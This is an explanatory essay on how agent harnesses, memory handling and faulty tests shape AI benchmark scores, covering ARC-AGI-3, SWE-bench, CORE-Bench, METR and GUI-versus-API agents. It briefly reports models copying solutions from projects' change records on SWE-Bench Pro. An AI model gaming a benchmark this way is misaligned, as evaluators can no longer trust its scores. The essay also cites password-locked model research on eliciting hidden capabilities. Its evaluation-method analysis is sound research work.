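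The player starts each game without being told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player must work out that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

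ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, including 25 public ones that anyone can play. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. It accepted a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

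### How the scoring magnifies wasted actions

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person's count, h, as the baseline. A model that takes *a* actions earns:

level score = (h / a)²

The ratio can't count for more than 1.15, which limits the reward for a lucky shortcut. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are:

| Model's actions | Level score |
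|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 40 | 6.25% |
| 50 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%. An interface that makes a model forget what it has tried can therefore cut its score to a quarter, even if the model completes the same levels.

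The first models did so badly because they were failing to complete levels, not because of the squaring. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Because of the limit on actions, squaring can shrink a level's score by a factor of five at most, so Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than 2.5% without it.

### Why ARC Prize chose a minimal harness

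The official harness gave models no tools and only a few sentences of instruction, beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a model can give its action in ordinary text or in JSON, and the harness prompts it again if the JSON is invalid. A model is therefore unlikely to lose a game because of invalid JSON.

ARC Prize chose this design mainly to measure how a model handles a task nobody prepared it for. Its human testers got no briefing, and it wants models to start the same way. If a harness contained strategies for these games, the score would partly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. ARC Prize also chose the design so that every model would play under the same conditions.

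It supported this position with an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then ran the harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

ARC Prize concluded that models' performance was not limited by their perception of the grid or by the format of the API, the connection through which a program sends requests to a model. It also concluded that specially built harnesses are a poor way to measure progress, because success on games their designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones.

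The result doesn't fully support either conclusion. It shows that Opus 4.6 could send working actions through the API, and that the text version of TR87 contained enough information to win. But the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its record of the game. A short program can find objects or compare two frames cell by cell, so the model may not have had to read the grid unaided. The score of zero on BP35 also doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 misread the grid or failed to find a strategy.

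The Duke team also focused on managing the game's history, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls a central challenge because large grids soon fill a model's context window. Better memory could account for much of the success on TR87. Memory is also part of the interface, but ARC Prize's conclusion about perception and API format leaves it out.

On the second conclusion, TR87 isn't among the three games the paper says the researchers worked with. If that description is complete, the harness did carry over to one new game, but not to another.

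### What the replays showed

Replays are better evidence about perception. ARC Prize examined 160 replays from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. In the game with the paint, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by the sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined these facts into a plan. In a game about mirrored movement, it found a new rule at step 227 and then gradually shifted to rules that didn't exist.

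In these cases, the model saw what its actions did, so perception wasn't the main obstacle. ARC Prize concluded that the models couldn't turn local observations into a working theory of the game. That may be right, but a model that loses its reasoning after every action could behave similarly. The GPT-5.5 replays are also weaker evidence because the model's official runs returned no reasoning, so ARC Prize analysed a separate run in which it had asked the model to explain itself more.

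Perception may still be an obstacle for smaller models. ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place at an early stage of its competition to a harness built around Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model. The model could view the board as text, as an image or through a tool that zoomed in on parts of it. The winning team credited its gains to using images and to better base models.

ARC Prize also adjusted its own harness. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, its posts about the model's 1.5% score, announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

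### OpenAI turns on two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's staff found this puzzling, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They read its game logs and explained what they found in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness was throwing away two things:

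- **Private reasoning.** The harness deleted Sol's chain of thought, which users don't see, after each action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them.
- **Old messages.** When the conversation grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. One level of the public game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose access to the start of a level before reaching the end.

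OpenAI replaced the harness with one that used two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private text in the conversation, and compaction summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

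Under the squared scoring rule, Sol could have achieved an increase of this size just by using 41% fewer actions on the levels it was already completing. But it did complete new levels in at least one game. It finished all six levels of that game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI published an improved score only for retained reasoning and compaction together, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point gain came from each. OpenAI says that with retained reasoning, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies, and that compaction helped it preserve what it had learned.

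Separating the effects of the two settings would take four runs on the same games: one with neither setting, one with each alone, and one with both. Even then, each setting might not have a fixed share of the gain, because compaction can summarize only what is still in the conversation and so may help more when the reasoning is kept there. OpenAI also moved the harness to a newer API and measured the limit in tokens instead of characters, although it says the two limits are similar because each grid character is usually one token.

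Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. In that respect, they resemble the commas that helped GPT-3.5 add long numbers. The experiment is good evidence that the official harness understated what Sol could do. OpenAI was testing its own model, but it used public games and settings that any API customer can turn on, so others can check the result.

The result is weaker evidence that Sol was better than its competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. Sol's score came from the public games, but Opus 5's official result, recorded in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), came from the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as its public one, Sol would have scored about 22%, which is below Opus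 5, though this is only a rough guess.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as deliberately easier. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private set and expects systems to score lower on them. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the official harness, which fits the paper's description better.

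### Chollet's distinction

The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, responded by ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings that were available to every customer and had not been developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

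This is a sensible limit, and it differs little from the original policy. According to the original paper, the official leaderboard would test models as companies serve them through a general-purpose API, without special preparation for the games. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that standard, but a harness that replays human moves doesn't. The Duke harness is harder to classify because running code to search a long history is a general technique, but the researchers developed their version for these games.

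The minimal harness may also have been less neutral than it looked. According to The Decoder, people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features already available in Claude's. If so, the same harness gave Claude a better memory than OpenAI's models, and using it for both wouldn't be "species-fair" in Firestone's sense.

The boundary between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain of thought, which outside researchers applied to GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1. The foundation expected the best harness ideas to move behind the API in the same way.

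### GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the semi-private games. It calls its minimal setup the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, without showing it to ARC Prize, and uses compaction. These are the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the differences calculated from them:

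| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
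| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses each harness's best score, and those scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. It is smallest at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that reasons longer on each turn can rederive lost information or write better notes.

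Scores with the Provider Adapter are so high that the differences between them mean little, especially because ARC Prize runs each test only once. At maximum effort with this adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it could have been considerably less efficient and still scored close to 100%.

The Standard harness also slowed Astra down in games it solved. ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort setting, including public games, that Astra solved with both harnesses. In these, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times as fast.

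Astra's result supports ARC Prize's claim about perception much better than the Duke experiment did. ARC Prize gives models no code tools by default, and Astra still solved nearly everything. At least for this model, neither reading the grid nor naming an action was a serious barrier. The documented difference between the interfaces behind its two scores is what each let the model remember.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though both the model and the harness had changed. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Higher spending may have contributed to it. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all of Astra's runs cost more than that, so the limit could have held back an earlier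 model but not Astra.

The more capable model had the larger format gap here, whereas in Hu and Frank's study more capable models usually had smaller ones. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score by 25 points on the public games and Astra's by 36 on the semi-private games at maximum effort. The comparison is loose because the gains come from different sets of games. A better player may have a larger gap because it works out more about a game, so it loses more when the software deletes its reasoning.

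### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% with it set to "low". Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even if each of the 55 games had been an outright win or loss, with independent results, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 8 points, and the actual difference is 17.7 points. But this is the strangest result in the table, and such results are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

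ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, but the harness design suggests a reason. With effort set to "none", Astra can only work through a problem in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. With "low", Astra may reason privately and write only a short reply, and the harness deletes the private reasoning. Astra would then reason slightly more on each turn but have less of its earlier work to draw on. At higher settings, the extra reasoning could make up for that loss.

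This explanation is an inference, but it is consistent with the other column, where the software kept the private reasoning and "low" did slightly better than "none", as one would normally expect. Researchers could test it by checking whether Astra's visible replies were shorter or less informative at "low" than at "none". If they were neither, the explanation would be wrong.

The row for "none" also gives a reason not to credit retained reasoning with all of the gain in OpenAI's experiment. At this setting, the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra did no private reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, and most of the gain would have come from how it handled the rest of the conversation, including compaction. This doesn't settle what happened with Sol, which is a different model and played at maximum effort.

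### Two harnesses for two questions

ARC Prize now reports both scores and says they measure different things. The Standard harness score compares models on the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, because the harness supplies all the necessary information and lets the model decide what to write down. Taking good notes is a useful ability, and Astra showed some of it by inventing a compact notation for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. The 62.7% score is a fair measure of how well Astra plays when it can keep only what it chooses to write.

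Deleting Astra's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and they didn't have to write it all down before each move. The Provider Adapter comes closer to their situation. Deleting the reasoning adds an auxiliary demand to the task of working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, so 99.9% is the better measure of whether Astra can do that.

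The comparison is more even when it comes to incentives to save actions. According to OpenAI, models don't know how ARC Prize scores them, so they have no particular reason to save actions. People received $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions.

Letting the model run code would instead give it an advantage over the human testers. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its outside testing partners that lets a model run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

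ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score shows Astra is AGI. It notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Near-perfect scores on public games

Other companies have announced scores close to 100% with Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, reports a score of 99.95% and adds that Nvidia reached 100% with its own harness.

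The Strands team presents the gap between its score and the official 30.16% as a measure of how much intelligence goes unused without a harness, but the two runs also differed in games, tools and memory. The team's result covers 25 games, the number in the public set, while the official score came from the semi-private set. The team also gave Opus 5 tools for searching files and running code, and the model wrote 734 scripts.

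The team also says its harness is the same one developers use in ordinary products. The underlying toolkit may be general, but the published code includes parts of PRO-LONG and instructions for formatting ARC-AGI-3 actions. Under Chollet's standard, a harness that contains information about the benchmark's format doesn't qualify for the official comparison. Anyone can also tune software or train a model on the public games.

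The scores could still be accurate. The Strands team published its code, and the result suggests that Opus 5 can solve the public games when it has files to search and programs to run. Showing that it can also solve new games would require a test on games that the designers haven't seen.

ARC Prize's competition provides that kind of test, and its early results suggest that more software doesn't always help. The first-place team's model wrote and ran Python, and ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-crafted tools made the model worse. The second- and third-place entries had a different model, Gemma-4-31B, choose actions in JSON, so their lower ranking doesn't show that JSON was the problem. The third-place harness could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had all the extra features switched off. Its author also found that scores on the public games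 didn't reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

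## Software and research tasks: the interface an agent works through

A player in ARC-AGI-3 has at most seven kinds of action, while an agent fixing a bug in a large software project has to find the right file among thousands, read part of it, change a few lines, run the program and, if it still fails, read the error message. The harness has to make each of these steps possible.

### SWE-agent and its commands

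SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, were the first to show systematically how much the interface matters for this kind of work. They started with GPT-4 Turbo in an ordinary Linux shell, where a user types commands. To change several lines in the middle of a file, the model had to rewrite the whole file or use a terse search-and-replace command, and neither showed what had changed. SWE-agent added simpler commands:

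- To read a file, the model opens a window of up to 100 numbered lines and scrolls through it.
- To edit, it gives the first line, the last line and the new text, and then sees the result.
- If an edit introduces a serious error, such as a missing bracket, the software discards the edit, displays the error and asks for another attempt.
- A search lists up to 50 matches. If there are more, the software asks for a narrower search.

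On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with the plain shell. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its prompt, with a shell agent that had none. The gain is 7.0 points when both have an example and 9.0 when neither does.

The researchers then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Change | Problems fixed |
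|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the error check | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |

One percentage point is only three problems, so the differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The edit command clearly mattered, since without it SWE-agent did no better than the plain shell. People searching in a text editor view results one at a time, but when the model was given results this way, it tended to step through every match and use up its budget. It did better with no search commands.

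The interface doesn't explain most of the remaining failures. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the unsolved problems by cause, 23.4% came from a string of failed edits, but 52.0% came from a fix that was wrong or too narrow. A better editor could help with the first group but probably not the second.

The plain shell has since become a standard way to compare models. According to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), the official "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, with the same prompts. Bash is a common Linux shell, so this setup is close to the weak baseline from 2024. The leaderboard doesn't test each model with and without special commands, so it doesn't show whether those commands still help.

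### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results using its code and data. The agent has to set up the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The team running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tested many models on the benchmark with one harness, CORE-Agent, so that the scores would be comparable.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness for programming, and that some of the grading was wrong. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, confirmed both claims. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of remaining failures:

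| Harness | Grading | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | Original | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | Corrected | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The new harness therefore added 35.6 points and the corrected grading another 17.7.

The original grader accepted a numerical answer if it fell within a range calculated from three manual runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer. The team marked Opus 4.5 correct on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. Adding those eight to the original 35 correct tasks would leave one failure instead of two, so one of the nine had probably been counted as correct already.

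The team didn't report regrading the CORE-Agent run, which may have lost points to the same errors. Even if it had lost all eight of those tasks to them, its corrected score would be 27 of 44, or 61%, still 34 points behind Claude Code. The grading errors therefore can't explain the harness effect.

Other models gained less, and one did worse:

| Model | Solved with CORE-Agent | Solved with Claude Code |
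|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 of 45 | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 of 45 | 21 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 45 | 35 of 45 |

Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks could easily be due to chance. But it ranked above Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent and last with Claude Code. Using the same harness for every model made the scores comparable, but it didn't make them a fair ranking of the models' ability.

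Kapoor and colleagues suggest two explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

### METR finds almost no difference

METR measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step, rates them and carries out only the one it rated highest. Critics have objected that METR may be underestimating the models because its harnesses are less polished than the products programmers use.

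METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this objection. It compares Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, and in Triframe. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours METR's own harness, though not significantly.

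METR also checked whether the comparison was unfair. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Fixed patterns had caused the same kind of fault on maths tests. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its preliminary result.

Both products are designed for a person to check in on the work, but nobody did so in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." The absence of a person to respond may have put the products at a disadvantage they don't have in ordinary use.

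The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good. METR used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better. It doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller improvement could matter.

### When the harness makes a difference

Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent, but showed no measurable gain on METR's tasks when Claude Code replaced ReAct. The tasks also differed. If Opus 4.5 needed Claude Code to work well, it should have done badly in ReAct. METR's result therefore makes Kapoor's first explanation less likely and suggests that something about CORE-Agent lowered the model's CORE-Bench score.

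The detailed instructions may not have been the only problem. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a page on HAL's website, lists a score of 33.3% in another harness, the HAL Generalist Agent. If Opus 4.5 were run on CORE-Bench in ReAct, a score near 78% would show that a simple loop was enough, while a score near 42% would suggest that Claude Code has something these tasks need.

Large effects seem to come from harnesses that make a necessary step difficult. For example, GPT-4 Turbo had no reliable way to edit files in a plain shell, and the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted models' reasoning. Once a model can read files, edit them, run programs and see the errors, further refinements to the harness may add little. A strong model also needs less from its harness, since it can write its own search command or notice that an edit failed.

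### Tests that reject correct programs

Even with a good interface, a model can write a working program and fail because the tests are wrong. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid this. It contains 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers checked for fairness.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

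- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution doesn't need.
- In 26, they were too wide and checked for features that the problem description didn't mention.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to a problem about pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The report asks for pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The person who originally fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing a function with that name, which the report never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a function called `read_hint` fails because the test file crashes at the import, before checking anything.

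In a problem about the mathematical function `nthroot_mod`, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The tests check all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 kept failing them. Tests that reject correct programs cause such failures, so flawed problems were more likely to end up in the sample. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362, but there is no reason to expect the same rate among those.

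If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the small recent gains on the benchmark were a poor measure of whether models were still improving.

But some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. One required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django had introduced a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Flawed tests can therefore give a lower score to a model that writes a correct program than to one that remembers the original.

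OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation after finding flaws in about 30% of the tasks. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The interface was partly at fault because it gave the models access to the answers.

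Kapoor and colleagues noticed that many grading errors appear only once agents become good. When they created CORE-Bench, the best agent scored about 20%, and almost all the failures were genuine. Opus 4.5 later often solved tasks by valid methods that the designers hadn't expected. As scores approach 100%, errors in the test may account for a larger share of the remaining failures, so checking them by hand becomes more important.

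### Screen and mouse against direct commands

Some agents use a computer as a person does, through the windows and buttons of a graphical user interface (GUI). The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a place to click or text to type. Other agents call a program's functions directly through an application programming interface (API). *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) explains that one function call can replace a series of menus and clicks. The first careful comparisons found that the API was the harder format, contrary to what one might expect.

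*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D program Blender. The programs offered their functions to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of doing so.

| Steps a person needs | Screen | Functions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
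| 5 to 10 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All tasks | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The model scored lower with functions mainly because many functions were missing. In 48% of the failures with functions only, the program didn't offer the functions the task required. Those failures don't measure the model's ability, since it had no way to succeed. Leaving them out raises the score to about 69%, almost the same as with the screen. The screen condition also had the advantage of letting the model run shell commands.

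Few of the failures in the screen condition came from using the screen itself. Yan and colleagues attribute 7% of the failures to imprecise clicks or buttons the model couldn't find, 19% to hitting the five-minute time limit, and 73% to poor reasoning.

*GUI vs. CLI* reports a similar pattern for agents that use a command-line interface (CLI) with ready-made skills. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks and the best command-line agent 48.2%. After the researchers added missing skills, the command-line score rose to 69.3%. They used the program that checks the answers to decide which skills to add, so the new skills may suit these tasks unusually well.

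Direct access had a clearer advantage in software development. In *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025), agents worked in VS Code by looking at the screen, typing and clicking. They sometimes matched or beat agents with specially built tools, but they had trouble reading the crowded screen and ignored many of the editor's useful features. They improved significantly when they could use those features without going through the screen.

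Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran the most closely matched comparison, in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They built their own software, so the screen and the API offered exactly the same operations, and they gave the same Gemini Flash model the same inputs in both conditions.

| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Follow directions through a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a place by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
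| Mark part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

No difference exceeded four points, and neither interface was consistently better. This is good evidence that a recent model can use a mouse without losing much accuracy. But the experiment used navigation and image tasks in specially designed programs with a few clearly labelled controls, so the result may not carry over to an editor with hundreds of small buttons.

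A model offered both routes may not use them well. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) added functions to a set of desktop tasks and found that they made most models more accurate and reduced the number of steps. But, as *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) notes, even strong models used the functions on only 36.3% of the tasks. Some tasks had no useful function, so the ideal figure is below 100%, but a model accustomed to clicking may also overlook a function that would be faster.

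### Whether using the screen is part of the job

If a test is meant to measure whether a model can fix a bug, clicking on the right menu is an auxiliary demand. A programmer could do the same work by typing commands, and a misplaced click doesn't show whether the model understands the code. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) goes further and argues that companies should redesign software for agents, because today's programs suit people's needs rather than agents'.

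Other jobs require using the screen. The Decoder reports that Microsoft researchers recommend screen control for older programs without an API, for mobile apps that restrict outside access, and for checking how a program looks. An agent that never looks at the screen can't tell that a button is hidden behind a picture, even if the code runs without errors. In the test *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent writes code and operates the resulting software within the same task.

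The screen also has a practical advantage over functions, which someone has to write in advance. An agent that can use a screen can in principle do anything a person can do with the program. A company that wants to automate office work done in old software should therefore count a failure to click the right button as a real failure. If it only wants to know whether the model can calculate an invoice, it should give the model the figures directly.

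## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to read a failure

In each of these disputes, a model did badly on one version of a task and better on another. People mostly agree about the scores but disagree about what went wrong in the harder version. There are four main possibilities:

- Faulty test: the grader marked correct answers wrong, or nobody could have completed the task as set.
- Irrelevant demand: the test required something besides the ability in question, and the model succeeds without that requirement.
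- Relevant demand: the part that the model fails belongs to the ability people claim it has.
- Supplied ability: the easier version does work that the model couldn't do.

| Case | Finding | Kind of failure | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers graded by a fixed phrase | The grader missed many correct answers | Faulty test | No |
| River Crossing with six or more pairs | The puzzle had no solution | Faulty test | No |
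| SWE-bench Verified | Some tests rejected working programs | Faulty test | No |
| Desktop programs without a screen | Many necessary functions were missing | Faulty test | No |
| CORE-Bench | A new harness and corrected grading raised Opus 4.5 from 42% to 95% | Faulty test and irrelevant demand | Partly: nobody has isolated the old harness's fault |
| Adding long numbers | Commas prevented most errors | Irrelevant demand | No |
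| Maths in JSON | Solving first and formatting afterwards recovered most of the loss | Irrelevant demand | Partly: a second attempt may have helped |
| Judging grammar | The davinci models' probabilities were right but their answers were near chance | Irrelevant demand | Yes: relevant if the claim is that they can proofread |
| Hangman | Most models kept a secret word once they had a notepad | Irrelevant demand | Yes: relevant if the claim is about the chat product |
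| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with better memory | Irrelevant demand | Yes: ARC Prize expects an AGI to manage with its own notes |
| Counting letters | Models could spell words but often didn't use the spelling | Relevant demand | Yes: irrelevant if the claim is only about counting |
| Base-9 addition | GPT-4 fell from 98% to 39% | Relevant demand | Partly: worked examples recovered much of the loss |
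| Two-step questions without written reasoning | Models that had learned the facts separately scored at chance | Relevant demand | Yes: irrelevant if only the answer matters |
| Trick puzzles with two given answers | Small models did better at choosing than at solving | Supplied ability | No |
| ARC grids with a list of objects | GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many | Supplied ability | No |
| Tower of Hanoi | Models failed to list the moves but could write a program that does | Supplied ability | Yes: Chan counts the program as understanding |
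| Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet | GPT-4 matched people once it could run code | Supplied ability | Yes: Webb and colleagues call counting an irrelevant demand |

Most of the disputed rows depend on how people state the claim, so more data wouldn't settle them. The false-belief stories don't fit the table, because neither "thinks" nor "goes" can be the neutral wording.

The cases also differ in whether a better model can overcome the obstacle. GPT-4 judged grammar well when asked, and several newer commercial models did no worse when Lee and colleagues asked for a set format. But no model can solve an impossible puzzle or call a function that doesn't exist. Deleted memory is in between, since GPT-6 Astra partly made up for it with good notes.

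### Removing a demand or supplying the ability

The hardest distinction is between help that removes an obstacle to using an ability and help that supplies the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model possesses an ability if it performs well with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability. For translating single words from French, a prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary isn't.

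Millière and Rathkopf look at the cause of the failure instead. They count a demand as separate from the ability if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute when it succeeds. The software that deletes a hangman host's reasoning plays no part in choosing a word, so that demand is separate. Carrying is part of the procedure of addition, so a carrying mistake in base 9 would be a failure of the ability itself. This is a good criterion, but applying it to a failure inside a network requires knowing which parts normally produce the right answer, and researchers seldom know that.

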